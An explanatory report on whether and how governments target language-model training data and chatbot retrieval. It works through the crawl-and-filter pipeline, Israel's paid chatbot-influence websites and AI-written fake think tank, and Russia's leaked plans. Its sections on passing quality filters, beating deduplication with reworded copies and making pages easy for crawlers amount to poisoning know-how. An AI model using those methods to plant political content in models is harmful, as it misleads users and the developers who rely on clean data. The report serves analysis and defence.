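# Forecasting whether and how governments will deliberately target the training data of language models

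## How text reaches a language model and where a government can act

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer collects a training corpus, a very large body of writing mostly from the public web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model predicts that writing well. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses or corrects. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on these models, and the chatbots can also search the web while answering a user.

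Language models are trained on public text, so anyone who publishes on the web, as governments do in large volume, has some chance of affecting what a model later writes. Documents from 2025 and 2026 show that Israel has paid to influence what models write and that a contractor of the Russian presidency has planned to do the same. The forecasting problem is how many other governments will follow, and whether they will target training data or only the pages chatbots look up. These are separate routes into a chatbot's answer, and a government may succeed with one while missing the other.

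### The training route

Suppose a foreign ministry publishes an English web page arguing its side of a border dispute. Before the page can enter a training corpus, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) has to find it. Baack (2024) writes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Almost every other developer that discloses its sources appears to use Common Crawl.

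Common Crawl is a small American nonprofit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after working at Google, to give researchers and small firms the kind of web data that only large search companies then had. Its *About* page lists about 18 staff, an archive of more than 10 petabytes and the Elbaz Family Foundation as the main funder. The page also cites a Mozilla Foundation finding that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month, free to download. Its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest crawl covers 6 to 19 November and holds 2.20 billion pages, about 35% of them at addresses the crawler had never visited.

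Common Crawl collects only a sample of the web. It ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a score that rises as more domains link to a site, with direct links counting most. The crawler visits high-scoring domains more often and collects more of their pages, although it also gives some priority to new addresses and those it hasn't visited recently. Nobody screens the content except for spam. Common Crawl's director told Baack that anyone who wants to change what a model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". A ministry's page therefore has a decent chance of being collected if it is on an established government domain with many inbound links, but a poor chance if it is on a new domain that nobody links to.

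A site's design also affects whether crawlers capture its text, sometimes by accident. *Pravda in the pipeline*, a 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked at Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that redistributes state media under other names. Many of its sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive holds those pages without the article text. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, by contrast, offers crawlers a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes them easy to copy quickly.

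An archived page is still a long way from a trained model. The best public view of the remaining steps comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the full data pipeline for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these counts:

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl up to 31 December 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
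| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Roughly one document in eighty got through. The starting figure counts repeated captures of the same page, so the odds for a distinct page are better. The language filter kept only English, so it would have removed a version the ministry published in any other language. The next filter removes near-copies, including documents that appear on several domains and differ only in headers or footers, and keeps the most recent one. A hundred mirror sites carrying one article therefore count about as much as a single site. For many copies to survive, they need different wording, which language models can now supply cheaply.

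After deduplication, the Olmo team sorted the remaining text into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. Their quality classifier was trained largely on chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text. The mix also gave science and software far more weight than they have on the open web. A page of political argument probably does badly under such rules, and a calm explainer in question-and-answer form probably does better. Web pages from Common Crawl made up 76.1% of the pretraining mix.

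None of these filters screens text by whose viewpoint it carries. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers tried to keep out Russian state propaganda by removing blacklisted domains in every language and filtering Russian-language text by topic. They knew of no earlier model whose makers had tried this, so a forecaster should not assume that developers routinely screen out state text.

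If the page survives, the model learns from it alongside billions of others. Olmo 3 then went through midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of selected text, of which 22.5% again came from the higher-quality part of Common Crawl. In post-training, the model imitated example answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and received rewards for good ones. This stage can teach a model to call the border disputed whatever the ministry wrote, but the model may still retain the ministry's text. In a memorisation test, DFRLab gave a Meta model that had not gone through post-training the opening of an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and the model continued it almost verbatim. Such tests work poorly on chatbots because post-training obscures what the underlying model absorbed.

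### The retrieval route

In retrieval, a chatbot looks up web pages when a user asks a question. A search engine's crawler first visits the ministry's page and adds it to an index. When a user later asks who owns the disputed territory, the chatbot runs a search, reads the pages that rank highest and writes an answer from them, usually with links. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights.

Companies nominally separate the two routes. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search, while a third agent fetches pages when a user's request calls for them. A site's owner can admit one and refuse another in robots.txt, the file that lists which crawlers may visit. Search indexes also overlap. Fox (2026) points out in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that a site that blocks Google's crawler disappears from Brave's search engine too,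 which Claude uses to search the web.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, tested how models answer questions about territorial disputes when they look up information in different countries' state media. Answers to the same question already varied with the language in which it was asked, and state media written for foreign audiences widened the gap most.

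### How the routes differ

Text can reach a chatbot's users months sooner through retrieval than through training. A chatbot can cite a page as soon as a search index holds it, and OpenAI needs only about 24 hours to act on a change in a site's search settings. By contrast, Olmo 3 used crawls up to the end of 2024, and its report appeared in December 2025. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) used crawls up to October 2025 and came out in April 2026. With similar lags, a page that entered Common Crawl in November 2026 would first reach a model's users between about May and November 2027. This estimate rests on only two models, but anyone who wants to sway an election eight weeks away has little reason to target training data.

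Text takes longer to reach a model through training than through search, but it lasts longer. Fox explains that indexed text drops out when a site's owner blocks the search crawler and the index refreshes, whereas text a model has learned from stays in that model. Developers can also reuse the text to train later models. *MobileLLM-R2* (November 2026), a paper on small models for phones and similar devices, reports a corpus that its developers assembled partly from datasets other groups had released, including the Common Crawl portion of Olmo 3's data. A page from a 2024 crawl that passed the Allen Institute's filters could therefore have been used to train another group's model two years later.

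Outsiders can easily observe retrieval by asking a chatbot questions and recording which sites it cites. Training is harder to observe because most commercial developers keep their corpora secret. Anyone can search Common Crawl for a domain, but finding it there proves only that a developer could have used it. A memorisation test can show that a model learned a text, but a negative result does not rule this out, since a model may absorb a claim without being able to recite the article.

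DFRLab contrasts retrieval and training most sharply on repair. In its account, a company can block a bad source's domain at lookup, but can fix a corrupted model only by fully retraining it, which is very expensive. This is roughly right about the weights but goes too far about the chatbot's answers, which further post-training or better pages at lookup can also change. How reliably post-training does this is uncertain, and Baack doubts that it can fully contain what a model picks up from unfiltered web text. Retraining also helps only if the developer cleans the corpus first. Common Crawl never alters its raw archive files after writing them, and datasets worldwide contain copies.

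### Why "LLM grooming" blurs the two

LLM grooming means publishing content in bulk so that language models absorb it or cite it. The term causes confusion because it covers both training and retrieval. *TildeOpen LLM* uses it to mean flooding training data. DFRLab uses it for attempts to shape chatbot answers in general, then separates retrieval from training. In a 2025 commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Alena Radina treats "AI grooming" as another name for data poisoning, which properly means adding text to a training corpus to change the model's behaviour. However, Radina tests the idea on two chatbots that replied with links to news sites, which is mostly a test of retrieval.

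Training and search are easy to confuse because one page can serve both purposes. If a site admits both of OpenAI's crawlers, the company may use a single visit for training and for search. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google plans to let one opt-out signal cover both training and the web lookups behind Gemini's answers. An observer who sees only a false answer cannot tell whether it came from training or from a lookup. *TildeOpen LLM* describes the apparent aim of flooding training data, then cites an audit in which ten chatbots repeated a Russian network's claims, but the audit's result fits equally well with chatbots that looked the claims up.

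### Ways a government can act

| Action | Does it touch a training corpus? | Does it touch retrieval? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing in bulk | Yes, if crawlers find the pages and filters keep them | Yes |
| Building reference-style sites | Yes, with better odds of passing quality filters | Yes |
| Releasing datasets | Yes, without any need for a crawl | Only if the text is also on web pages |
| Controlling its own media for other reasons | Yes, as a side effect | Yes |
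| Regulating or owning a model | Only if the state decides what goes into the corpus | Only if the state decides which sites the chatbot may use |

Bulk publishing is the crudest of these methods, and deduplication makes it less effective. A site that resembles an encyclopedia or a research institute gets through quality filters more easily, because developers often train their quality classifiers on text such as Wikipedia's. Baack relays a warning that strict filtering of this sort favours pages that superficially resemble good text. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) presents Common Crawl's free guide for marketers who want to be "in the crawl that trains" AI systems, and all of its advice would be just as useful to a government ministry.

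Text released as a dataset can reach developers without passing through a web crawl. *MobileLLM-R2* kept the quality filters that came with the datasets it reused and added its own selection on top. Whoever prepares a popular dataset therefore makes choices that later developers inherit. If a government openly released clean, well-labelled text in a language that has little of it, developers would probably use it.

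Control of domestic media may matter more than any of this. State-coordinated media is news text that a government has scripted or selected, wherever it appears. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, with known state-scripted articles and with articles from a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention the party's plenary meetings, the share reached 24%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. This can happen without any government intending to influence language models, because censorship and party newspapers are far older than chatbots. The effect on a model may be the same as that of a deliberate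 campaign, but a forecast about deliberate targeting has to exclude unintended influence.

Other publishers also affect the balance when they withdraw their pages, because state text then makes up a somewhat larger share of what remains, without any state having to act. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a group of American publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting their pages and delete those it already holds (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). Refusing will soon take less work, because OpenAI has committed to a shared robots.txt signal in the coming months, alongside Google, Microsoft and Anthropic (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*).

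A government can use regulation or ownership to influence a model from inside the developer. A law might ban certain text from the corpus, dictate answers that the developer then trains into the model during post-training, or keep some websites out of a chatbot's search results. Only the ban on text changes the corpus. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a classifier that removes "policy-prohibited data" before pretraining, which could be used to enforce such a ban. A state that owns the model can choose the corpus directly.

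### Two tools for the forecast

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 governments had run covert campaigns on social media and that 8 of them took up a newer channel within three years of its first known use. The base rate would be 8 out of 40, or 20%. A forecast for a similar government would start at 20% and change as evidence about that government came in.

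The likelihood ratio determines how far a piece of evidence moves a forecast. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For example, the claim might be that a government targets training data, and the evidence a public tender that asks for text "for AI training". If 30% of governments that target training data would issue such a tender, and 5% of those that do not, the ratio is 30/5, or 6. A starting probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%.

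Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 barely changes a forecast, however striking it looks. For example, a chatbot answer that links to a ministry's page is very weak evidence that the model was trained on that page, because the link would appear whether or not the page was in the training data.

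## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

Nobody could score a forecast on the question "Will governments target training data?" as it is worded. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, include a test named after the psychologist Phil Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant who read the question say definitively whether the event happened? Here, the clairvoyant would first have to ask whether a public relations firm counts as a government, whether a party newspaper that ends up in a corpus by accident counts as targeting, and what the deadline is.

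Even a simple-looking bet can be hard to settle. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. Metaculus addresses this problem by replacing a vague theme with several specific questions, each with defined terms, a date, a source that settles it and a fall-back source. A question that is easy to settle may still miss what people wanted to know, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a portfolio of questions.

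### Fixing the terms

A workable definition is that a government deliberately targets training data when a state body, or someone it pays or directs, commits money or staff to producing or supplying text, with the stated aim that language models learn from the text and so answer differently on a political matter. Targeting model answers is a wider category that includes this one, because it requires only the aim that models answer differently, by whatever route.

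**Government** covers ministries, agencies, armed forces and, in a one-party state, the ruling party. Contractors count when a state body pays or directs them, even through intermediaries. For example, the American firm Clock Tower X (2026) files its contracts under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), the US law that requires people paid by foreign governments to influence Americans to disclose their work. Its June 2026 form lists an advertising company, Havas Media Network, as the foreign principal, and the State of Israel appears only in the description of the work. The Jerusalem Post traced a similar chain for another firm, Piro, which works for Havas on behalf of LaPam, Israel's government advertising agency.

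Volunteers do not count just because they sympathise with a government. Asia Business Daily's *Deoksugung Fountain Mistaken for Changdeokgung Pond?* describes how VANK, a private Korean group, trains young people to find and correct chatbots' errors about Korean heritage. Its work would meet this part of the definition only if a public body paid for or directed it. Nationality is not enough either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced a fake research institute to operators "very likely" in Russia but named no state body behind them.

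Targeting is **deliberate** if someone with authority over the work has stated an aim that concerns models as well as human readers. This strict standard will miss governments that do not state their aims. A looser one would require inferring intent from effects, which can also arise without intent.

**Target** refers to effort, so a programme counts even if it changes no model. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found little evidence that Russian sites had groomed four popular chatbots. It attributed most of the chatbots' citations of those sites to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable text that a few interested sources dominate the answers. That result helps in judging whether a campaign worked, but it cannot settle whether anyone attempted one.

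The **training corpus** criterion requires language about the text models learn from, such as "pretraining", "training data" or a crawl archive. Language about search rankings or citations counts as retrieval. The verb "train" is not enough. A leaked plan from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a contractor for the Russian presidency, includes a monthly target of "training" six AI platforms on edited articles 500 times. The verb is in quotation marks in the translation in *Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog. Developers pretrain models on their own schedule, so a monthly quota fits better with staff pasting articles into chatbots or trying to get the articles cited. The plan may still refer to training data, but its wording does not establish this.

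**A political matter** is the conduct, leaders, institutions, wars, territorial claims or disputed history of the state itself or of a rival. Without this condition, a ministry that gave developers a dictionary would count as targeting training data.

### Grades of evidence for intent

A signed contract or budget line is the strongest evidence, because it commits someone to pay for a described service. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Clock Tower X's contract provides for websites and content to deliver "framing results on GPT conversations". This proves that a state was paying to influence chatbot answers, but not how the firm tried to do so, whether it delivered anything, or what that part of the work cost. The contract of June 2026 lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, all labelled "Digital Advertising".

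A leaked plan can be more candid than a public filing, but it needs authentication and shows only what somebody proposed. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that most of the 73 SDA files carry no company logo. European officials and researchers judged them genuine from their content and style, and Bloomberg used historical domain records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed. These checks support the files' authenticity, but they don't show that the client approved every project in them. In one chat from 2024, a Kremlin official was still waiting for a superior's approval. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out that people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so the plan's numbers warrant particular caution.

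An official's statement is good evidence of what a government says it intends, but weaker evidence of what it has done. Estonia's justice ministry announced that it was giving Meta access to almost 4 billion words for training. According to ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*, by that evening the ministry had retitled its press release to say that Meta was "interested" in the data, and had told a newspaper that there was no separate deal. Statements are also a skewed sample of government projects, because officials announce the ones they are happy to defend.

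Site design is even weaker evidence of intent. It rests on the argument that some sites make sense only if they are meant for machines to read. DFRLab considers the Pravda network "almost certainly" intended to shape model responses, and its audit points to the site's crawler settings and sitemap. However, ordinary news sites publish sitemaps too, so a sitemap alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Enormous output with almost no human visitors would be stronger evidence, though the site's owner might only want search traffic. Design also doesn't show who is paying. A site that crawlers read poorly could still be aimed at models, because its operator may not know that Common Crawl's crawler ignores JavaScript.

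The weakest grade of evidence is presence in a corpus. By DFRLab's count, Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The number would have grown in the same way if the site's owners had never thought about language models, so the increase does not prove targeting. Presence does not prove training either. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, yet DFRLab could not get a Meta model to reproduce the site's text. The domain where a text appears may not even identify its original publisher. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* study of Chinese state text in training data, found that only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains.

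A contract or budget line is enough by itself to settle a question. A leaked plan is enough once a government or two news organisations have authenticated it. An official's statement can establish the aim, but a separate record has to show funding or staffing. A site's design and its presence in a corpus can shift a forecaster's probability but can't settle a question.

### Boundary cases

State media that ends up in training data by accident falls outside the definition. Waight and colleagues believe the influence they measured has so far been "indirect and unintentional", and Margaret Roberts, a co-author, says in Clark and Kiderra's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that it is not evidence of governments controlling media "with chatbots in mind". Official web pages are excluded for the same reason. Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo*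 describes how a Korean search company's answer about disputed islands drew on Japanese foreign ministry material, but a ministry doesn't target a model just by publishing its territorial claims for anyone to read. Either case would count if a document showed officials rewriting the text for models to learn from.

Estonia is harder to classify because it fails only the condition about political matters: the minister's stated aim is the survival of the language. IES (2026) dates Estonia's decision to open the national language corpus to the beginning of 2025. In ERR News' *EKI*, Arvi Tavast, the head of the Estonian Language Institute, says that the institute and the ministry had spent years trying to persuade Meta to take the data. State employees did the work, and the data was intended for training models. The word "values" cannot be used to exclude Estonia, because Tavast too hopes for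 AI that "aligns with Estonian values".

Taiwan's case is similar. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online* announced a collection of texts from more than 200 agencies and invited model trainers to apply for it. The ministry later reported in *Government Supports AI Through Open Data* that Google was among the applicants. It describes the texts as reflecting Taiwan's "cultural characteristics and perspectives". The defence ministry won an award for its contributions, which may well carry the official line on China. But the declared purpose of the collection is linguistic and cultural, so Taiwan doesn't count unless an official declares a political one.

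The hardest case to classify is WanJuan, a collection that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory offers free to developers worldwide in Chinese and five other languages. Pierson and Wang report in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* that its design aligns it with "mainstream Chinese values", and that a national plan calls for China to share its datasets abroad. In a one-party state, such values plausibly include political positions. But a laboratory would need the same alignment just to serve Chinese developers, whose models must follow the party's official narratives, and the claims about spreading influence come from outside analysts. It is better to leave WanJuan out of the main count and tally openly supplied corpora separately. If WanJuan did count, the question of whether a state has targeted training data would already be settled.

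Openness is not the reason these corpora are excluded. Clock Tower X's websites disclose that they act for Israel, and its contract still counts as targeting model answers. It does not count as targeting training data, because the relevant clause mentions only conversations. Responsible Statecraft's report on the contract explained that GPT models learn from data across the internet, but the reporter added that explanation.

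### The five questions

In the table, "political content" is short for content meant to change what language models answer on a political matter.

| Question | Deadline | Threshold | Settling source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will a newly public document show that a state other than Israel or Russia has paid for political content? | 31 December 2027 | One contract, budget line, invoice or court finding that first appears after 5 December 2026 | FARA filings, procurement portals and court records; failing those, two news organisations that have examined the document |
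| 2. Will a public document name training data as a target of political content? | 31 December 2027 | One contract, budget line, authenticated plan or official statement, from any state, that refers to pretraining, a training corpus or a crawl archive | As for question 1 |
| 3. How many states will public evidence show to have targeted model answers? | 31 December 2028 | A contract, budget line or authenticated plan for each state; separate forecasts for at least 3, 5 and 10 states | As for question 1, plus official attributions |
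| 4. Will public records show that one state spent more than $10 million on political content in 2027? | 30 June 2028 | Only sums that a document assigns to this purpose, in nominal US dollars | FARA contracts and financial statements, national budgets |
| 5. Will a published study trace a change in a major model's answers to one state's programme? | 31 December 2028 | A change of at least 10 percentage points against a comparison model or earlier version, on prompts fixed in advance and with web search off; a documented programme; evidence linking its text to the change | A peer-reviewed paper, or a report by the developer or a government AI institute |

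A major model is one behind a chatbot with at least 100 million monthly users. Question 1 excludes Israel and Russia because its simplest form, whether any state pays for such content, was answered in 2025. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common failures, and a second Israeli contract would be a trivial way to resolve the question. Question 3 starts its count at two states, Israel because of its contract and Russia because of the authenticated SDA plan.

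### How late discovery biases the answers

All five deadlines apply to what the public record shows, because nobody can check on a given day what governments are doing in secret. The answers therefore depend on detection as well as activity. The delay between an activity and its disclosure varies widely by source. FARA gives an agent ten days to register, and Clock Tower X filed its June 2026 contract five days after it was dated, although the payments in it start with April. The SDA files go back to May 2023 and reached the press in 2026. The fake institute that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 had registered its website 18 months earlier.

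This biases question 1 towards "no", more for some governments than for others. FARA reveals states that hire agents to influence Americans, so a ministry whose own staff write Arabic pages for Arabic-speaking users would leave no filing. A "yes" is most likely to come from a government that buys publicity in Washington, and a "no" is weak evidence about the others.

The bias is stronger for question 2. A public contract can describe the service in general terms, while the reasoning about crawlers and corpora stays in internal documents that only a leak or a court case would expose. A single leak could change the answer to "yes", so the result depends partly on luck.

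Question 3 will undercount programmes, especially the newest ones. If half of all programmes come to light within 18 months, a count at the end of 2028 will miss more than half of those that began after June 2027. The count could also rise because more journalists are looking, rather than because more programmes have begun. A forecaster who records when each state's programme began and when it became public can later tell these two explanations apart.

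Spending totals change after the first filing. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reports that Clock Tower X's original $6 million contract grew to $9 million in a December update. Question 4 allows six months after the year ends for such corrections. Its $10 million threshold is more than the value of that whole contract, and chatbot work was only part of the contract. Vague labels are a bigger problem than late corrections. The seven payments in the June 2026 contract come to $31.5 million, but none of that would count toward the total because no line mentions models. Leaving them out probably understates the spending on influencing chatbots, but counting the full sum would include ordinary advertising.

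The delays add up in question 5. New text takes perhaps six to twelve months to reach a model's users through training, and someone then has to discover the programme, run the tests and publish. *Nature* received Waight and colleagues' paper in October 2024 and accepted it in April 2026. At that pace, a peer-reviewed study of a programme that began in January 2027 would miss the deadline even if researchers knew about it from the start. A developer with access to its own training data could report much sooner. There is also a smaller bias in the other direction, since studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that find none.

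## What governments have already done

Israel is the only state with a public contract to change how chatbots answer. A contractor of the Russian presidency proposed similar work in a leaked plan. The purpose of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network is disputed. China supplies training datasets to foreign developers and explains this mostly in economic terms in its official documents.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

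Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's campaign manager for part of the 2020 race, owns Clock Tower X, a firm in Medina, Ohio. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) dates the firm's contract to 8 September 2025. The contract was with the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group that handles several of Israel's publicity campaigns in the United States. Sludge (2025) reported that Parscale registered under FARA on 18 September for work worth $6 million through the end of the year. According to Responsible Statecraft, the firm's contact in Israel was Eran Shayovich, chief of staff at the foreign ministry. Havas had earlier paid another American firm, SKDKnickerbocker, $600,000 to run a bot farm on social media. SKDKnickerbocker ended its registration two days after Clock Tower X drafted its contract.

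Most of the contract concerns young Americans. At least 80% of the content had to suit Gen Z audiences on TikTok, Instagram, podcasts and similar outlets, with a minimum of 50 million impressions a month. The firm also agreed to include Israel's messages in the programmes of Salem Media Network, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive, and to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT, or generative pre-trained transformer, is the type of model behind ChatGPT. The wording is awkward, but it probably means that new websites should change how chatbots present Israel. The contract sets no target for this. The Washington Examiner reported that the firm is judged by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches.

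Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, did the technical work. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the team built a simulated AI platform and watched which of the team's own pages it picked up. Pages did best when they had solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade AI systems directly, but that a publisher can make them "more likely to retrieve" its material when someone asks a question.

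Stouffer's remark, the clearest statement on record of how this programme influences chatbots, describes retrieval. The contract supports this reading, since it also requires monthly search engine optimisation, which is work to raise pages in search results. However, Stouffer had a reason to describe the programme modestly, because helping a chatbot find facts sounds better than changing a model. The qualities that Market Brew looked for would also help a page pass the quality filters that developers apply to training text. Influence on training could therefore be a welcome side effect, but nobody involved has publicly named it as the goal.

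Counts of the websites differ, partly because the firm kept adding new ones. Poulson listed nine brands, one of them a video channel, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. Axios counted nine websites in April 2026, and the Washington Examiner found at least 11. Each has its own theme and looks like an independent organisation. Allyvia promotes the military alliance with the United States, Econora covers trade, and Fact Signal is styled as a fact-checking service. Justorium, which covers law, ran an article accusing Wikipedia of coordinated bias on Gaza.

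Drop Site, an American news outlet, found that most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*. The main video on Allyvia's homepage had 364 views when Poulson looked. Publishing hundreds of articles for so few readers would make sense if the articles were meant for machines. But the sites are also used to reach people. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) reports that a text-message campaign under the same contract sends Americans links to Parscale's sites.

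### How much of the money paid for chatbot work

| Public by | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6 million to 31 December 2025 | The whole campaign | Sludge |
| December 2025 | $9 million | A $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising | Poulson, Washington Examiner |
| May 2026 | More than $15 million received | The whole campaign | The Intercept |
| June 2026 | $31.5 million scheduled for April to October | "Digital Advertising" | Clock Tower X |

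Drop Site and others put the contract's value at $46.5 million, which equals the $15 million Clock Tower X had received by May plus the $31.5 million in the June schedule. The true total may be slightly lower because both figures could include April's instalment. The schedule shows only what Havas agreed to pay.

Much of the sum went to work unrelated to chatbots, contrary to headlines that attach all of it to them. The Intercept traced about $13 million that Clock Tower X passed on to other companies. SparkFire, whose software conducts text conversations with the public, received $6 million. Portman Road Strategies, a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, received just under $5 million for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. A Salem subsidiary received more than $500,000 for advertisements.

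Ynet, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes millions of text messages from supposed members of a group called "Friends for Peace", signed Emma, Sarah or John. The messages were meant to persuade the people who received them, so they count as AI-assisted propaganda, though a forecaster could mistake them for attempts to change models because AI wrote them.

Subtracting those three payments from the first $15 million leaves about $3.5 million. This had to cover the websites, videos, research, close to $500,000 for a software developer, and Clock Tower X's fee. Some of Portman Road's money may also have paid for the sites, because staff from another of Shields's companies helped to produce them. A reasonable guess is that chatbot work cost $1 million to $4 million of the first $15 million, or roughly 7% to 27%. The same share of $46.5 million would be $3 million to $12 million.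 The lower half of that range is more likely, because every later payment is labeled as advertising. The Intercept puts Israel's whole public diplomacy budget for 2026 at $730 million, so even $12 million would be under 2% of it.

### Drop Site's look at training data

*Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), Correio do Brasil's Portuguese version of a Drop Site report, explains how the reporters searched Common Crawl for Parscale's network of sites. They had Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, query the monthly archives and count pages from the sites, then checked a sample by hand. The sites began to appear in the archives early in 2026.

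Drop Site calls this infiltration of the training data, but a page's presence in the archive shows only that developers could have trained on it. *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* relies on the example of GPT-3, which took most of its training text from Common Crawl. OpenAI released that model in 2020 and has since disclosed far less about its sources. According to a forum post that quotes the article, Drop Site concedes that the pages are "a drop in the bucket" of the archive.

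Timing is another reason for caution. If text takes six to twelve months to get from a crawl to a model's users, pages captured in January 2026 would have reached them between July 2026 and January 2027. Drop Site published its chatbot tests on 28 July, early in that period. Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave Allyvia as its main source for an answer about military cooperation. It had looked the page up to answer the question, which is consistent with Stouffer's description of the work.

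### Parscale's defence

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that journalists "didn't 'uncover' anything" because the firm's FARA filings disclose the websites and the work. He is largely right about the disclosure, and few influence campaigns have left such a large public record. Every site has a footer naming Clock Tower X and the State of Israel. The U.S. Department of Justice's register lists 38 filings of the firm's published material between 29 May and 2 August 2026 alone.

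People who get the content through a chatbot may not see the disclosure, though. The Intercept points out that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to find it. When Drop Site asked five chatbots about one of the sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot left it out. Training would probably make this worse, because developers commonly run software that strips menus and footers from web pages first. A model could then learn an article's claims from text that no longer includes who paid for them.

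Parscale also defends the content as accurate information that corrects false claims spread by Iran, but its accuracy has no bearing on whether Israel is targeting models. He confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and called it "ethical and critical" to get accurate information into AI systems. Together with the contract, his confirmation leaves little doubt about intent.

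### Piro and the Hanover Institute

Israel's second known chatbot project became public in August 2026. Piro, a New York media company working for Israel's government advertising agency through Havas, runs a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The site looks like a research organisation's, but Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* found no real think tank behind it.

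The site published 124 reports in nine days (Wullman, *124 reports in nine days*, 2026). The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) put the total at more than 560,000 words, or about 4,500 a report and 62,000 a day. The titles are the kind of questions people type into a chatbot, such as whether there is a policy of starvation in Gaza. One of the reports Piro filed with the Justice Department, the Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), concludes that leading chatbots show measurable bias against racial, ethnic and religious groups.

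404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* ran three of the articles through Pangram, a tool that detects machine-written text, which classified all three as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies. Three articles are a small sample and such detectors make mistakes, but no plausible team of human researchers writes 62,000 words a day. The articles have no bylines because, according to the site, findings should rest on their sources and the subject attracts harassment. The site also says that every page names the firm responsible for the articles.

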